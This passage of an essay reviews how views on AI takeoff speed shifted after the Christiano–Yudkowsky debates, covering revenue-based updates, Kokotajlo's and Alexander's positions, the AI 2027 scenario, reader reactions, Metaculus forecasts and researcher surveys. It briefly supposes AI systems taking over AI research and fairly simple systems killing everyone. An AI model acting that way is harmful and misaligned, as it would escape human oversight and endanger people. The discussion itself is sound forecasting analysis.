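A second comment from 2023, almost certainly also by Christiano, discusses how AI revenue should change people's views. On the slow view, general AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view it earns less, and he suggested spreading the probability evenly over the six tenfold increases between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue was then around $1 billion, so two of the six had already passed without a takeoff. This outcome had a probability of two thirds on the fast view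 and was nearly certain on the slow view, so it should multiply the odds in favour of slow takeoff by 3/2. If revenue reached $100 billion without a takeoff, the factor would be 3.

He complained that supporters of fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, did not acknowledge this as evidence. He also reported raising his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, from 25% to 50%. The two updates are compatible because fast progress can bring a one-year doubling closer even as growing revenue makes a leap from obscurity less likely.

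Steven Byrnes, who expected a fast takeoff, rejected the calculation. He thought that language models were not early versions of AGI, so his view of takeoff implied nothing about how much money they would make. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium and isn't undermined when somebody measures it. Christiano answered that a theory of *fast* takeoff has to predict that weaker systems won't transform the world first. That seems right to me, although it leaves open how the probability should be spread. Someone who thought that ordinary AI would probably level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would have had little reason to update in 2023. Byrnes did accept that anyone who had not expected language models to become so capable, himself included, had to change their views.

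### Kokotajlo, Ngo, Shulman and Alexander

After the first Christiano–Yudkowsky transcript appeared in November 2021, Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%. He then explained that he meant "fast" in the intuitive sense, and that his estimate by the doubling test was closer to 85%. His reason was Bensinger's list of what a slow takeoff would require. AI would have to become capable enough to double world output in four years without leading to superintelligence in that time. Researchers would have to choose to develop it, businesses to find large uses for it, and regulators to let them.

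Bensinger stated that Yudkowsky put the chance of a slow takeoff far below 30%, and Yudkowsky replied "Affirmed". A reader then guessed 5% for a slow takeoff, 80% for a fast one and 15% for something else, but those figures are not Yudkowsky's own.

Bensinger's list is less damaging than it looks. Seven independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, would all hold only 21% of the time. But an AI useful enough to attract researchers would probably attract businesses too, and governments under competitive pressure might then relax their rules. The more strongly the conditions are correlated, the closer the chance that all of them hold comes to 80%.

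Ngo wrote in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because he had considered only a small proportion of the arguments that mattered. Shulman stated his position in detail in September 2021 but did not describe it as a change.

Alexander sided mostly with Christiano in 2022. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he wrote that Christiano had convinced him not to put much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. He also thought Yudkowsky needed specific evidence that better technology would bring no returns for a period and then immediately lead to superintelligence. OpenAI's programming model Codex already seemed to be making AI research slightly easier, which suggested to him that the feedback loop had begun.

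In June 2023 Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten as "penance for my previous mistake" of calling what Davidson was modelling "slow takeoff". He now described progress that was both gradual and frighteningly quick. This probably changed how urgent the gradual scenario seemed to his readers. He did not adopt Yudkowsky's view on whether progress would be continuous.

Kokotajlo and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The systems improve step by step, as Christiano had expected, but the last steps come so close together that the economy has little time to respond. Someone from either side of the 2018 argument could have come to hold this view.

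### How readers received the 2018 essay

One reader of Christiano's essay reported becoming more confident in a continuous takeoff. Another praised the essay but became less confident, because he already knew Christiano's opinion and had expected more convincing arguments for it. Christiano replied that people who know his views "should update away half the time" when they hear his reasons. He is right about readers who had already given his opinion the proper weight, so counting how many readers moved towards him is a poor way to judge the essay.

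Others changed what they thought the dispute was about. One commenter had associated slow takeoff with a vague sense that existing institutions would cope and that nobody needed to worry. After reading the essay, he saw that Christiano expected the world to go crazy earlier. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum moderator Raemon recalled that he had long assumed a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time.

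LessWrong members later reviewed the best posts of 2018. One reviewer judged the essay sound because it was charitable to people who disagreed, though he thought its claims were closer to opinions. He valued it for making the two sides easier to understand but voted against including it in the collection, because it came from the middle of a conversation that newcomers would find hard to follow.

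MIRI's silence also affected opinion. *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, which opened a discussion in 2019, said that the longer nobody answered, the less likely it seemed that supporters of fast takeoff were right. Bensinger had to explain that the lack of a reply did not mean agreement. Lukas Gloor replied with several arguments for a hard takeoff and said that neither Christiano nor AI Impacts had wholly convinced him. He hoped that people who found his sketch weak would not move further against a hard takeoff as a result. Some of the apparent shift towards continuity between 2018 and 2021 may therefore have happened because supporters of slow takeoff were writing while MIRI was busy.

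### The classic arguments under scrutiny

Around 2020, people in the field also discussed whether the case for AI risk had quietly changed. Older versions often described a single seed AI that improved itself in days, while newer ones described more moderate scenarios. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, reviewed the older arguments in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had relied heavily on the idea that AI would go quickly from having little influence to being far more capable than people, and that few people had examined their reasoning closely. He did not conclude that AI was safe and still wanted people to work on the risks.

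Garfinkel's criticism probably encouraged researchers to state their arguments without assuming a sudden takeoff. This change doesn't show that a sudden takeoff won't happen, since a researcher who gives it a 30% chance may still prefer an argument that also works in the other 70% of cases.

### After the 2021 conversations

Alexander summed up the effect of the debate on its audience as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69% chance that world output would double over a four-year period before it doubled over a one-year period. This was close to Christiano's own figure, but the forecast had fallen by about 4% after the debate. Rafael Harth, a reader, ran a simple survey on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky), and the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

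Both results moved towards Yudkowsky, but the Metaculus forecast of 69% still favoured Christiano, while the median of 7 among Harth's respondents was clearly on Yudkowsky's side of the scale. The questions also differed, and someone could believe in a four-year doubling and still think that Yudkowsky had argued better. Harth's respondents had followed the transcripts closely enough to answer, and the Metaculus forecast could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the debate.

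Readers also noticed that Christiano's prediction of smooth progress in crowded fields depends on where one draws the boundary of a field, a problem the two men had not resolved. If a small group built a transformative AI with some new technique, a gradualist could say afterwards that hardly anyone had been working on that technique. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one, and that in an important field people notice and invest in it well before it overtakes. On his account, both approaches improve continuously, and there is plenty of data before the new one pulls ahead.

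The critic then suggested that new ideas might mostly change the slope of progress, without causing an immediate jump. Christiano found this broadly compatible with his own view. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years, but unlikely within five. So some of their apparent disagreement about continuity was about how far ahead one could extend a trend.

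Raemon thought some people agreed with Christiano because a world with a gradual takeoff seemed easier to understand and gave them something useful to do. He found such a world potentially more frightening, since partial changes could upset any careful plan and fairly simple systems could kill everyone before a superintelligence existed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 and 2022, Grace and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers about an intelligence explosion. The respondents had recently published at one of two leading conferences. The first survey had 352 responses, about 21% of the people contacted, and the second had 738, about 17%. Each person received only some of the questions.

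In surveys in 2016 and 2022, researchers read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then chose how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In 2016, 51% chose "about even chance" or higher, and in 2022, 54% did. Even if everybody had answered, the sampling error on the difference between two surveys of this size would be about three percentage points, so there is no good evidence of a change.

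About half of the respondents to these surveys took some kind of explosive feedback seriously, both before and after GPT-3. Their answers can't show whether a consensus for continuity formed, because Christiano could have agreed with the argument as readily as Yudkowsky. Neither survey's question mentioned a jump or a single project, and the five-year period in the question begins only after AI does nearly all the research.

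### How far a consensus formed

People who worked on AI safety came closest to a consensus about the recent past. By the mid-2020s, many on both sides accepted that measured progress had been smoother than a sudden-breakthrough view might suggest. One commenter who was mildly surprised by this smoothness still offered to bet at two-to-one odds that Christiano's central predictions, including the four-year doubling, would prove false.

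Opinion on that narrower forecast seems to have moved away from the 2018 essay, and its author's view moved too. The evidence for any general shift is thin, consisting largely of comments by people who chose to write them, one small reader survey and a forecasting question that measures economic growth. Nobody seems to have regularly surveyed the same group of safety researchers on whether they expected progress to be continuous.
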